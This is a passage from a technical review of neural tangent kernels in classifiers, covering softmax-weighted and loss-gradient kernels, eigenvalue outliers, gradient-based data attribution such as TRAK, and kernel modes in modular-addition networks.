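| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.64 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.96 | 0.040 | 0.0016 |
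| 0.999 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.0040 | 0.000016 |

Subtracting the mean logit at each input before differentiating removes the common shift without changing the weight of confident inputs.

### Which kernel sets the pace of learning?

Under cross-entropy, gradient descent changes the logits at the rate −ηKr, where r lists the residuals of all inputs and classes. The probabilities change at S times that rate. The labels are fixed, so the residual changes at the same rate as the probabilities:

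dr/dt = −η S K r

The modes of learning at any moment are the eigenvectors of SK, not of K. SK is generally not symmetric, so its eigenvectors need not be perpendicular. But if u is an eigenvector of the Fisher-weighted kernel with eigenvalue λ, then S^½u is an eigenvector of SK with the same eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of the Fisher-weighted kernel are therefore the learning rates under cross-entropy, and multiplying its eigenvectors by S^½ gives the corresponding patterns of residuals.

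The probability kernel SKS applies to a different loss, the squared difference between a classifier's probabilities and the one-hot labels. Ren notes that classifiers can also be trained on this loss. Its gradient contains an additional factor of S.

| Training loss | Error that decays | Matrix that sets the rates | Kernel with the same eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the logits | logits minus targets | K | Logit |
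| Cross-entropy | probabilities minus labels | SK | Fisher-weighted |
| Squared error of the probabilities | probabilities minus labels | SKS | Probability |

The modes under cross-entropy are only local in time, because S changes with the predictions even if K does not. Take a single input with two classes, and let q be the probability of the wrong class and k the kernel value of the logit difference. Then

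dq/dt = −ηk(1 − q)q²

When q is small, each halving takes about twice as long as the one before. Going from 0.01 to 0.005 takes about 100/(ηk), and going from 0.005 to 0.0025 takes about 200/(ηk). With a fixed eigenvalue, both halvings would take the same time.

The modes can settle if the targets are not one-hot. Label smoothing replaces the labels 1 and 0 with, for example, 0.95 and 0.05. If the network fits those targets, p(1 − p) approaches 0.0475 instead of zero. The remaining error then decays exponentially, as long as K is also nearly constant.

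Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* that smoothed targets keep wide networks in the lazy regime. They treat softmax as part of the loss, so their kernel is the logit kernel. Without a penalty on the parameters, the result holds for the logits after subtracting their mean at each input, and these centered logits determine the probabilities. With one-hot labels, a penalty on the distance between the parameters and their initial values also keeps wide networks in the lazy regime.

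### Outliers in random networks

Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, worked out how softmax changes the largest eigenvalues. They studied fully connected networks with Gaussian random weights and independent Gaussian inputs, where the hidden width M grows while the number of outputs stays fixed. Their analysis requires the networks to have biases or an activation function whose average is not zero, such as ReLU.

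In this limit, the cross blocks of the logit kernel become negligible, and the per-class kernels are all the same. Each has the value a for an input paired with itself and a smaller positive value b for any two different inputs. For N inputs, the constant vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue a + (N − 1)b, and the other N − 1 eigenvalues are all a − b. With 100 inputs, a = 2 and b = 1, the large eigenvalue is 101 and the rest are 1. The large eigenvalue occurs once for each of the C logits, so the full kernel has C equal outlier eigenvalues.

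They coincide only roughly in finite networks. Karakida and colleagues computed the spectra of 100 random tanh networks, each with width 200, ten outputs and 100 inputs. The eigenvalues formed two separate groups, and the upper group disappeared when the ten largest eigenvalues of each network were removed.

With softmax, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix still grows in proportion to the width, but the outliers spread apart. With many inputs, each outlier is approximately the logit outlier multiplied by an eigenvalue of the average of S over the inputs. Suppose a network with three classes predicts probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on every input. S then has eigenvalues of about 0.407, 0.133 and 0, so three logit outliers of 100 become 40.7, 13.3 and 0. If the three probabilities were equal, the outliers would be 33.3, 33.3 and 0, so the spreading comes from unequal probabilities.

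Karakida and colleagues state that the softmax kernel has C large eigenvalues, but this calculation gives at most C − 1 outliers when there are many inputs, because S removes any shift common to all the logits. They also show that no eigenvalue of the softmax kernel is larger than the corresponding eigenvalue of the logit kernel. Since the eigenvalues of S never exceed 0.5, each softmax eigenvalue is at most half as large as its logit counterpart.

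They then subtracted from each logit its average over the dataset. This removes the constant pattern from every logit, and with it all the outliers. (Subtracting the average over the logits at each input instead removes the common shift.) With the dataset average subtracted, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for linear outputs stays of order 1, instead of growing with the width, when the number of inputs grows in proportion to the width. The softmax outliers also disappear, as long as the subtraction comes before the softmax.

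In these random networks, the leading modes therefore reflect only the average gradient, not differences between inputs. A related effect can occur after training. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) analyses a two-layer ReLU network that fits its targets exactly under squared loss. Because ReLU outputs are never negative, the dominant eigenvector of the network's Fisher matrix points along the average gradient.

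### From random to trained networks

Karakida and colleagues also tracked the eigenvalues during training. They used gradient descent on cross-entropy to train three-layer networks with a width of 2,000 and two outputs on 100 artificial inputs, labelled by a second network with the same architecture. Over five random seeds, the largest eigenvalue for the logits stayed almost constant, while the largest eigenvalue for softmax fell towards zero. As the probabilities approach the one-hot labels, every entry of S approaches zero, and so does the Fisher-weighted kernel.

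Extra width does not prevent this kind of change. Liu and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer and widths from 30 to 1,000,000 on artificial data. The kernel changed less as width increased when the output was linear, but it changed significantly at every width when the output was a softmax. The theorems about constant kernels therefore do not cover the probability kernel, even for networks whose logit kernel hardly changes.

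The constant logit eigenvalue is the part of the experiment least likely to carry over to ordinary training. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* proves that, with one-hot labels and no penalty on the parameters, the logit kernel eventually drifts from its infinite-width limit, and that extra width does not eliminate this drift. In the VGG19 network that Baratin and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the largest logit eigenvalue grew more than a hundredfold.

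The fall of the softmax eigenvalue is more robust. In cross-entropy training, the part of the Gauss-Newton matrix that comes from the output gradients keeps growing, but the curvature of the loss shrinks as the network classifies examples by wider margins. Late in training, the shrinking curvature outweighs the growth in the gradient part, and the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix falls (*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021)). The largest eigenvalues of the logit kernel and the Fisher-weighted kernel can therefore move in opposite directions in the same network.

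Trained classifiers also tend to have about as many outliers as classes, but the cause may be different. The random-network theory assumes inputs with no class structure, whereas outliers in trained networks can reflect differences between classes.

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) confirms the general shape of the spectrum. It reports Gauss-Newton eigenvalues that decay exponentially, and summarises earlier measurements as a bulk near zero with a few outliers. A few modes may therefore account for much of the Fisher-weighted kernel, but the eigenvalues alone don't show what those modes represent.

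Hessian spectra are weaker evidence about this kernel because the Hessian includes the second term, which depends on the residuals. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters on short passages from Wikipedia and found very large negative eigenvalues. The Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so these must come from the second term. The estimate used only ten Lanczos steps, but it suggests that the Hessian of a large language model can't simply be used in place of its Fisher matrix.

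*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) measures a softmax-weighted spectrum for single contexts, meaning the text that precedes a prediction. It uses WᵀSW, where W is the output matrix with one row per token. This matrix describes how the prediction responds to a change in the last hidden vector, not in the parameters, so it isn't a tangent kernel. Its trace is the sum over tokens of

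pₐ ‖wₐ − w̄‖²

where wₐ is the row for token a and w̄ is the average row, weighted by the probabilities. The study uses these same terms, sorted by size, as predictions of the individual eigenvalues. By this rule, a token contributes a large eigenvalue if it is both fairly likely and far from the average in the output matrix. The kernel over parameters would also depend on how far the network's weights can move the hidden vector in that direction.

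## What changes when the kernel is built on loss gradients?

The loss-gradient kernel requires a label for every input, in addition to the network and inputs that the logit and probability kernels use. It gives the most weight to inputs on which the network is badly wrong, and the labels can reverse the sign of the kernel's value for a pair of inputs. A pattern that is the same for every input can therefore become one that separates the classes.

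### Errors set the weights

Recall that each entry of the loss-gradient kernel is

L(x, x′) = r(x)ᵀ K(x, x′) r(x′)

where r is the residual and K(x, x′) is the C by C matrix of logit kernel values.

The entry L(x, x′) measures how much a small training step on x′ lowers the loss on x. A negative entry means that the step raises it. If gradient descent trains on the summed loss of all N examples, the total loss falls at η times the sum of all the entries of L. A mode v with eigenvalue λ contributes

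ηλ (v₁ + … + v_N)²

to that rate. If the entries of v sum to zero, the mode contributes nothing, however large λ is. A large eigenvalue therefore doesn't mean fast learning, as it does for the logit kernel under squared loss.

At a minimum of the training loss without weight decay, the training examples' loss gradients sum to zero. The constant vector is then an eigenvector of the kernel with eigenvalue zero, so the entries of every mode with a nonzero eigenvalue sum to zero. The leading modes therefore consist of groups of examples whose gradients pull the parameters in opposite directions.

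With two classes, let p be the probability of the correct class. The residual is p − 1 for the correct logit and 1 − p for the other, so the loss gradient is −(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the correct logit and the wrong one. Each diagonal entry of L contains the factor (1 − p)². The next table compares this weight with those in the Fisher-weighted kernel and the kernel of a single probability.

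| Probability of the correct class | Loss-gradient | Fisher-weighted | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

The last two columns give a confident mistake the same weight as a confident success, because those kernels do not use the label. In the loss-gradient kernel, the mistake has 9,801 times as much weight as the success. If all the logit-difference gradients have the same length, one example whose correct label has probability 0.01 produces a larger eigenvalue than 9,000 examples at 0.99 that share a single gradient direction perpendicular to the first example's. Late in training, the leading modes may therefore correspond to mislabelled examples instead of patterns that the network uses to classify the rest.

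### Labels flip the signs

Take two balanced classes and a network that gives every input a probability of one half. Let y(x) be 1 for inputs in the first class and −1 for inputs in the second, and let D be the one-output kernel of the first logit minus the second. The loss gradient at x is −y(x)/2 times the gradient of that difference, so

L(x, x′) = y(x) y(x′) D(x, x′) / 4

If v is a mode of D with eigenvalue λ, then the vector with entries y(x)v(x) is a mode of L with eigenvalue λ/4. The spectra therefore differ only by a factor of 4, and the modes differ only by a sign on inputs in the second class. For example, a constant mode of D becomes the label function y in L, and a mode of D equal to y becomes constant in L.

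For example, suppose each class has two inputs, and D is 2.5 for inputs of the same class and 1.5 for inputs of different classes. D has eigenvalue 8 for the constant vector and 2 for the label function. The entries of L are 0.625 within a class and −0.375 between classes, so L has eigenvalue 0.5 for the constant vector and 2 for the label function. The eigenvalues alone don't show whether the leading mode separates the classes. The four-input example in the second section showed the opposite change, in which the pattern s separated the classes but the loss-gradient kernel had a constant mode.

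With more than two classes, the labels change the eigenvalues too. Suppose all C probabilities are equal and the logits do not interact, so that K(x, x′) is A(x, x′) times the identity. Then L(x, x′) equals A(x, x′) multiplied by 1 − 1/C if the inputs share a class and by −1/C if they do not. Suppose also that A is 1 for every pair of inputs, so the network cannot distinguish any of them. With ten classes of 100 inputs each, A has one nonzero eigenvalue, 1,000, and its mode is constant. L has nine nonzero eigenvalues, all equal to 100, and their modes are contrasts between classes that come entirely from the labels. A leading mode of L that matches the classes is therefore not evidence that the network has learned them.

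### A gradient for every possible label

The Fisher information matrix doesn't depend on the observed labels, because it averages over labels drawn from the network's own probabilities. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, writes out this average using extended gradients. Each input has C of them, one per possible label. The extended gradient for label c′ is the loss gradient that the input would have if c′ were its label:

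g(x, c′) = Σⱼ pⱼ(x) ∇fⱼ(x) − ∇f_c′(x)

Scaling each extended gradient by the square root of the probability of c′ and taking the inner product of every pair gives an NC by NC kernel with the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Fisher-weighted kernel.

The ordinary loss gradient is only one of the C extended gradients. Papyan (2019) pointed out in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* that the Fisher matrix is therefore not the second moment of the loss gradients. With two classes, if the network assigns probability p to the observed label, that label contributes p(1 − p)² to the input's weight in the Fisher matrix and the other label contributes p²(1 − p). The observed label's share of the total is 1 − p, which is half at p = 0.5 but only 1% at p = 0.99, so nearly all the weight comes from the other label when the network classifies an input confidently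 and correctly.

Papyan sorts the extended gradients by true class and possible label. The average for a class covers all its examples and all the wrong labels, weighted by their probabilities. This gives four groups of eigenvalues:

| Group | Number of eigenvalues | With ten classes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top outlier | 1 | 1 | Mean of the class averages |
| Large outliers | C − 1 | 9 | Differences between class averages |
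| Cross-class group | about C(C − 1) | about 90 | Differences between wrong labels within a class |
| Bulk | the rest | the rest | Differences between examples with the same class and label |

The count for the cross-class group is approximate. Each class has C − 1 wrong labels, but their average already belongs to the outliers. That leaves C − 2 independent differences per class, or C(C − 2) in total, which is 80 for ten classes. Papyan uses this smaller count when matching measured eigenvalues to their sources.

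Papyan used "knockouts" to find the source of each group of eigenvalues. A knockout removes one component of the Fisher matrix, such as the part that comes from the class averages, and checks which eigenvalues disappear. In VGG11, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with 136 images per class, removing the class averages eliminated the C largest outliers, removing the differences between wrong labels eliminated the cross-class group, and removing the variation between examples eliminated the bulk.

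The cross-class group's position relative to the bulk is less consistent than its source. In that VGG11 network, the group lay below the bulk, so its eigenvalues were not outliers. In the last layer of an eight-layer fully connected network trained on MNIST, it lay above the bulk. Longer training separated the group from the bulk, while more training examples made them merge.

The evidence for the C largest outliers is broader. For the 2019 paper, Papyan trained VGG11, ResNet18 and DenseNet40 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with 20 sample sizes for each pair of network and dataset. The outliers differed only slightly from the values predicted by the class averages. These averages play a similar role to the constant and the class contrasts in the three-value model of Seleznova and colleagues, although that model describes logit kernels.

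In the same paper's ImageNet experiments, the average extended gradients at first clustered by possible label, then switched to clustering by true class around epoch 10 in VGG16 and epoch 18 in ResNet50. The evidence is visual, from two-dimensional plots of ten randomly chosen classes, but it suggests that early outliers distinguish logits, as in the random networks of Karakida and colleagues, while later ones distinguish classes of input. Both kinds of structure can produce about C outliers, so counting outliers would not detect the change.

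A kernel that uses only observed labels can keep only part of this structure. The C extended gradients of an input, weighted by their probabilities, sum to zero. So for each class, the weighted average of the observed-label gradients points exactly opposite to the class average over wrong labels, and in a confident network it is much shorter. The observed labels can therefore produce a weaker version of the C largest outliers. But they provide only one average per class, so they cannot produce a separate average for each wrong label. Some of that information may remain as variation between examples, for instance between dogs to which the network assigns some probability of "cat" and dogs to which it assigns some probability of "horse".

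### The margin removes the fading

Correctly classified inputs fade from the loss-gradient kernel because of the factor 1 − p. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, avoid this by differentiating the margin

f = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of the correct class. The cross-entropy loss is −log p, so its gradient is −∇p/p. The gradient of the margin is ∇p/(p(1 − p)), and therefore

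∇f = −∇loss / (1 − p)

In terms of the logits, f is the correct logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the others. Its gradient is the gradient of the correct logit minus a weighted average of the other logit gradients, where each wrong class has weight pⱼ/(1 − p). With probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, and the first class correct, this is

∇f = ∇z₁ − 0.8 ∇z₂ − 0.2 ∇z₃

and the loss gradient is −0.1 times the same vector. If the first probability rises to 0.99 and the other two keep their ratio, the coefficients of the margin gradient stay the same, while those of the loss gradient shrink by a factor of ten. The squared coefficients of the margin gradient always add up to between 1 and 2, so confidence can barely change an input's weight.

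Using the margin leaves the sign effect in place. With two classes, the margin is the logit difference for inputs in one class and its negative for inputs in the other, so a constant mode still becomes the label function. In this case, Park and colleagues instead use the raw logit, which doesn't require labels.

The margin also connects Papyan's extended gradients to Korbit and Zanon's split of the softmax covariance. At a single input, the probability-weighted average of the extended gradients for the wrong labels is p times the margin gradient. Korbit and Zanon keep this direction, which contrasts the true class with the rest. They drop the competitor covariance, which is the spread of the wrong-label gradients around their average. A margin kernel therefore has no separate directions for the different wrong classes. Papyan's class averages and cross-class differences make an analogous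 split for a whole class.

The omitted part can be large. Korbit and Zanon trained a final layer on fixed features to recognise 196 types of car. At the end of training, the competitor covariance made up 40.85% of the trace of the full Gauss-Newton matrix, but test accuracy was 44.43% without it and 44.33% with it.

### Which output works best for data attribution?

Most direct comparisons of these gradients come from data attribution, which tries to trace a network's output back to individual training examples. TRAK scores the influence of training example i on a test example z as

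φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(xᵢ) (1 − pᵢ)

where φ is a randomly projected margin gradient and the rows of Φ are these gradients for all the training examples. The factor 1 − pᵢ restores the size of the residual, but only for the training example being scored. The full method also averages over several trained networks.

Park and colleagues test attribution scores by retraining. They train networks on 100 random halves of the training data and add up the scores of the examples in each half. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the margins of the retrained networks. For a small residual network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10, they changed one part of the formula at a time:

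| Version of TRAK | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.499 |
| Without the factor 1 − pᵢ | 0.391 |
| With weights p(1 − p) inside the inverse | 0.403 |
| Without the inverse matrix | 0.056 |

The theory of logistic regression requires the weights p(1 − p), which would turn ΦᵀΦ into a projected Fisher matrix, but the method did better without them. Inverting ΦᵀΦ matters most, because it removes the eigenvalues so every mode of the projected kernel counts equally on the training data. Without the inverse, the modes with the largest eigenvalues dominate the similarity, and this raw similarity barely predicted the effects of retraining.

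Park and colleagues argue against differentiating the loss because it is a highly nonlinear function of the margin, which makes a linear approximation inaccurate. They do not report a score for the loss. Their choice of output follows *Datamodels* (2022), which uses a similar margin, the correct logit minus the highest incorrect one.

TRAK can score well overall even if some of its steps are inaccurate. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) proves that TRAK can separate strong influences from weak ones but may get their exact ranking wrong. This is because linearising the network and projecting the gradients both introduce substantial errors. The paper's main theorems cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples.

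*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the loss and the margin more directly, in language models. Yu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so that they knew which documents had taught the model each fact. In one setting there were 50 facts with 50 documents each, plus an equal number of distractors that imitated the wording of the test questions. The simplest method they tested scores each document by the inner product of its gradient and the question's gradient, which with cross-entropy is an entry of the loss-gradient kernel. They measured the share of a fact's 50 documents that appeared among the 50 highest-scoring ones.

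| Gradient | All tokens | Top 10 tokens per document |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Margin | 0.35 | 1.00 |

A document's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. Under cross-entropy, the factor 1 − p shrinks the gradients of tokens that the model has learned to predict, including those that state the fact. Dividing the sum by the document's length does not help, because the gradients shrink before they are added. Using the margin instead restores these tokens' gradients, and selecting the top ten tokens keeps the others from outweighing them.

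The margin's advantage also held for real facts. On FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark of encyclopedia facts, it improved retraining test results for all three methods that Yu and colleagues tried, by up to 4.9 times.

Yu and colleagues also found that removing the factor 1 − pᵢ improved TRAK, whereas in the ablation by Park and colleagues, removing it lowered the score from 0.499 to 0.391. The results may differ because a model makes one prediction per image but many per document. The factor reduces the scores of images that barely affect training any more, but in a document it also shifts weight between tokens, towards those to which the model assigns low probability. Neither paper tests this explanation.

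Chang and colleagues compared the loss, the margin and the logit for language models in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) and found little difference between them, with the loss slightly ahead. Their method, TrackStar, traces the outputs of an eight-billion-parameter language model to its pretraining data. But they suspect that relevant passages can score poorly "due to saturation or other effects" while passages that repeat a loosely related phrase build up high scores.

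### Diffusion models

Diffusion models learn to generate images by removing noise. They have no classes, but their training loss also has a residual, ε − ε̂, where ε is the noise added to an image and ε̂ is the network's estimate of that noise. The loss is the squared length of this residual. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2023) introduces D-TRAK, a method that replaces the gradient of this loss in TRAK with gradients of other functions of the output.

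The table gives linear datamodeling scores, in percent, for a diffusion model trained on two classes of CIFAR-10. The quantity to predict is the training loss, and the columns give the number of noise levels over which each gradient was averaged.

| Function differentiated | 10 levels | 100 levels | 1,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 10.66 | 19.50 | 22.42 |
| Squared length of the output | 24.78 | 30.81 | 32.37 |
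| Average of the output | 24.91 | 29.15 | 30.39 |
| Largest entry of the output, in absolute value | 5.22 | 11.54 | 22.25 |

These scores are for held-out images. For generated images, the squared length of the output also beat the training loss, by 23.94 to 15.46 with 1,000 levels. The result is surprising because the network had been trained to minimise the training loss, and the scores had to predict that same loss. Zheng and colleagues call their choice theoretically unjustified and have no satisfactory explanation for why it works. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) also calls the substituted function "incorrect".

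Noise offers a partial explanation. According to *Concept-TRAK* (2025), random noise in the standard loss makes its gradients unreliable unless one averages over many samples. In the table, the gap between the training loss and the squared output shrinks from 14 points to 10 as the number of levels grows, which fits this explanation. But even with 1,000 levels, the training loss does worse than the squared output with 10 levels.

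The residual may explain part of the remaining gap. The gradient of the training loss weights each output's gradient by that output's residual (its error), while the gradient of the squared length weights it by the output itself. Residuals shrink as the network improves, but outputs do not. This resembles the fading in classifiers, though the analogy is untested. Avoiding the residual also isn't enough, since the largest entry avoids it and still gives a poor result.

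### Clustering the gradients of a language model

Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used loss gradients to look for separate skills in a language model. They computed the gradient of the loss for individual token predictions and measured the cosine similarity between every pair of gradients. They then sorted the predictions into 400 clusters using spectral clustering, which groups items using the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from their similarities. In many of the clusters, the predictions seemed to need the same skill.

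Cosine similarity removes the effect of confidence here. Each loss gradient belongs to a single prediction, so it equals −(1 − p) times the margin gradient, and dividing by its length cancels the factor 1 − p. The cosine similarity between two loss gradients therefore equals that between the two margin gradients, so near-certain predictions can be clustered as easily as uncertain ones.

The labels still affect a kernel built on loss gradients. If the model has a separate final linear layer, that layer adds a term to the kernel equal to the inner product of the two last hidden vectors times the inner product of the two residuals. When two predictions have the same correct token, both residuals are negative for that token, and their inner product is positive. When the correct tokens differ, it is usually close to zero or negative. Two predictions can therefore look similar partly because they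 have the same correct token, even if the model reaches it in different ways. A cluster is better evidence of a shared skill when its correct tokens vary.

Clustering also assigns each prediction to exactly one group. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably unrealistic, because predicting a token may take several skills at once. A prediction can, however, have a large value in several modes of the kernel. But the modes must be perpendicular to each other, and there is no reason to expect skills to be.

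## Which modes have been matched to known features?

Researchers have no independent list of the features that most trained networks have learned, so they can't check the networks' modes against one. Small networks trained on artificial tasks are an exception, because researchers can work out the features mathematically or build them into the data. Lin compared modes with known features in three such networks, using a different kernel for each.

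| Network | Training loss | Kernel | Known features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP for modular addition | Squared | Per-class, with the spectrum averaged over classes | Waves in the two inputs, their sum and their difference |
| Transformer for modular addition | Cross-entropy | Per-class, one layer at a time | Waves at a few frequencies |
| Autoencoder | Weighted squared | Full, with rescaled outputs | The 50 input variables |

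The autoencoder appears only in the first three versions of the paper. The latest version has a language model instead.

### Modular addition with a small MLP

The MLP receives two whole numbers, a and b, from 0 to 28, and must return the remainder when a + b is divided by 29. For 20 and 15, the answer is 6. The input is a list of 58 entries, with a 1 at position a in the first half, a 1 at position b in the second half, and zeros elsewhere. The network has one hidden layer of 512 units, which square their inputs, and it outputs 29 logits. Lin trained it on 70% of the 841 possible pairs.

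The Fourier features of this task are waves such as cos(2πka/29) and sin(2πka/29), where the frequency k is a whole number from 1 to 14. Earlier work by Andrey Gromov gives an exact solution built from them. Each hidden unit adds a wave in a to a wave in b of the same frequency and squares the result:

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

Here A is 2πka/29 plus a phase, and B is the same for b. Squaring creates the wave in a + b that the task requires, along with an unneeded wave in a − b. The output weights make the waves in a + b reinforce each other at the correct answer, while the other terms cancel across the hidden units.

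The kernel of the trained network had two blocks of 56 large eigenvalues, with a sharp drop after each. The input block, which had the larger eigenvalues, matched the waves in a and the waves in b. The sum block matched the waves in a + b and in a − b. Each of these four families has 14 cosines and 14 sines, which makes 56 functions per block.

Single eigenvectors did not match single waves, so Lin compared whole subspaces. Let u₁, …, u₅₆ be the eigenvectors of a block and f₁, …, f₂₈ the waves of one family, all scaled to length 1. Their overlap is

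Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ · fⱼ)²

The overlap is 28 if the block contains the whole family and 0 if the two are perpendicular. Mixing the eigenvectors within a block, as an eigenvalue solver may do when eigenvalues are equal, does not change it. Lin reports overlaps of 27.54 and 26.53 between the blocks and their Fourier families, against about 1.8 for random vectors. (In theory, 56 random directions among 841 have an average overlap of 56 × 28/841, or 1.86.)

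These overlaps are close to the maximum, but they do not test for waves specifically. The 28 waves in the variable *a* form a basis for all zero-average functions that depend only on *a*, because such a function has 29 values and one constraint. A complete overlap therefore means that the block contains these functions, whether or not the network represents them as waves.

Lin isolated individual waves by rotating the eigenvectors within the input block, sorting directions by how little they change when a or b increases by 1. This gave one direction per wave. But the smoothest functions on a cycle are always low-frequency waves, so this procedure would extract waves from any block that contains all functions of a and all functions of b. Lin acknowledges imposing smoothness on the inputs by hand.

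Lin also tested how these rotated modes extend to new inputs. Gradient ascent started from a random list of 58 numbers and adjusted it to raise the extended value of a mode that matched a wave in b. For a wave of frequency k, the half of the list that encodes b developed k peaks. Someone who did not know the features could have recognised this mode from the peaks, although the rotation had already separated the waves.

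### The input block exists before training

Lin found the input block in the untrained network as well. The formula for an MLP's input matrix, from the third section, explains why. A squaring unit has slope 2hᵤ(x), where hᵤ(x) is the sum that enters hidden unit u, so the input layer's kernel for logit c is

K_c(x, x′) = 4 (x · x′) Σᵤ V_cᵤ² hᵤ(x) hᵤ(x′)

where V_cᵤ is the weight from hidden unit u to logit c. The factor x · x′ counts the numbers that two inputs share. It is 2 for identical inputs, 1 if they have the same a or the same b, and 0 otherwise.

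In an untrained network, hᵤ(x) is the sum of one random weight for a and another for b, so the average of hᵤ(x) hᵤ(x′) is also proportional to x · x′. The kernel is therefore roughly proportional to (x · x′)², which is 4, 1 or 0.

Any pattern f(a) that averages zero is an eigenvector of this matrix with eigenvalue 31. When the matrix is applied to f, the value at input (a, b) includes 4f(a) from the input itself and 28f(a) from the 28 other inputs with the same a. The 28 other inputs with the same b cover all the other values of a, so together they contribute −f(a), which brings the total to 31f(a). The same holds for patterns in b. The constant pattern has eigenvalue 60, and the remaining 784 patterns have eigenvalue 2.

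The 56 modes of the input block therefore stand out before the network is trained on any labels. An untrained network with the same architecture would have the same block if its task were multiplication or memorising random answers. Lin traces the block to the factor x · x′ and to the symmetry of the inputs under shifts of a or b, and suggests that one could perhaps have predicted the use of Fourier features from it. But in this calculation all 56 eigenvalues are equal, so the initial kernel favours functions of a or b without favouring waves over the others.

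### The sum block grows during grokking

The sum block is absent at initialisation. With Gaussian random weights, the output layer's kernel is on average a constant plus a multiple of (x · x′)², so neither layer singles out functions of a + b.

Lin's network showed grokking, a sudden improvement on unseen data after a network has already fitted its training data. The network's accuracy on the held-out pairs jumped from 0% to 100% around epoch 90 of 500, some time after it had reached 100% on the training pairs. The eigenvalues of the sum block separated from the rest of the spectrum at about the same time. The same thing happened in networks that added modulo 19, 23 and 31.

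The modes changed more gradually. Directions in the sum block began to align with waves in a + b and a − b well before the jump, and became more closely aligned afterwards. An early version of the paper concludes that nothing special happened to the eigenvectors at the transition, while the latest version reports that Lin found the alignment changing fastest near the onset of grokking. These findings are compatible because a gradual change can still be faster at some times than at others.

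The sum block is better evidence of learning than the input block, because training created it. Even so, half of its modes are functions of a − b, which the correct answer does not depend on. These modes come from squaring the hidden units, and the output weights cancel them in the exact solution.

### Would another kernel give the same blocks?

None of Lin's experiments computes all four kernels (full, per-class, traced and summed) for the same network. For the MLP, however, their eigenvalues can be calculated from Gromov's solution. The calculation assumes that the weights follow the solution exactly, with waves of equal amplitude in both layers and all 14 frequencies equally common, and that there are enough hidden units for their random phases to average out. The table gives the eigenvalues divided by the number of hidden units, leaving out the constant mode.

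| Kernel | Waves in a or b | Waves in a + b or a − b | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-class | 34 | 17 | 2 |
| Traced | 980 | 496 | 60 |
| Summed | 3.8 | 15 | 0 |

The per-class kernel has the two blocks of 56 that Lin found. In this idealised network, this kernel is the same for all 29 logits, so averaging the spectrum over classes loses no information, and the traced kernel has the same modes.

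The summed kernel reverses the order of the blocks. The weights from each hidden unit to the 29 logits sum to zero because they form a whole number of wave cycles, so the input layer drops out of the kernel. Only the output layer's kernel remains, and its largest eigenvalues after that of the constant eigenvector belong to waves in a + b and a − b. A researcher would therefore conclude from the summed kernel that the network's leading features are the sum and the difference, but from the per-class or traced kernel that they are the two separate inputs.

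The full kernel adds information about the logits. The function that solves the task is a wave in a + b − q, where q is the number a logit stands for. This wave has an eigenvalue of 45 in the full kernel, higher than the 34 of most modes that depend on a or b alone. In a per-class kernel, the pattern in a + b has an eigenvalue of only 17, the average over all the ways of combining it with the logits, so it ranks below most modes that depend on a or b alone.

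A real network will deviate from these numbers. For example, if the output weights are much smaller than the input weights, the sum block can overtake the input block in the per-class kernel too. The order of the blocks in the summed kernel does not depend on the relative size of the two layers' weights.

### A Transformer that uses a few frequencies

A match in the Transformer is more specific, because each trained Transformer relies on a few key frequencies that differ from run to run. In Lin's main run, the key frequencies were 1 and 12. Each has a cosine and a sine, so a family contains four functions instead of 28. The symmetry of the inputs cannot explain why the kernel picks out those two frequencies.

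In the kernels of the attention layer and both MLP matrices, the leading modes matched functions that add a wave in a to the same wave in b. In the unembedding, the leading modes matched waves in a + b, and the next group matched the separate inputs. The overlaps were close to 3.9 out of 4. This order makes sense, since the network has to combine a and b before it can output their sum.

Four more runs, each with a different random seed and 4,000 epochs of training, showed the same pattern less clearly. The next table shows three of the overlaps, each with its maximum.

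| Test accuracy | Key frequencies | MLP input matrix, leading modes with separate inputs | MLP output matrix, next modes with a + b | Unembedding, leading modes with a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 3.82 of 4 | 2.70 of 4 | 3.94 of 4 |
| 96.9% | 4 | 7.34 of 8 | 4.35 of 8 | 6.41 of 8 |
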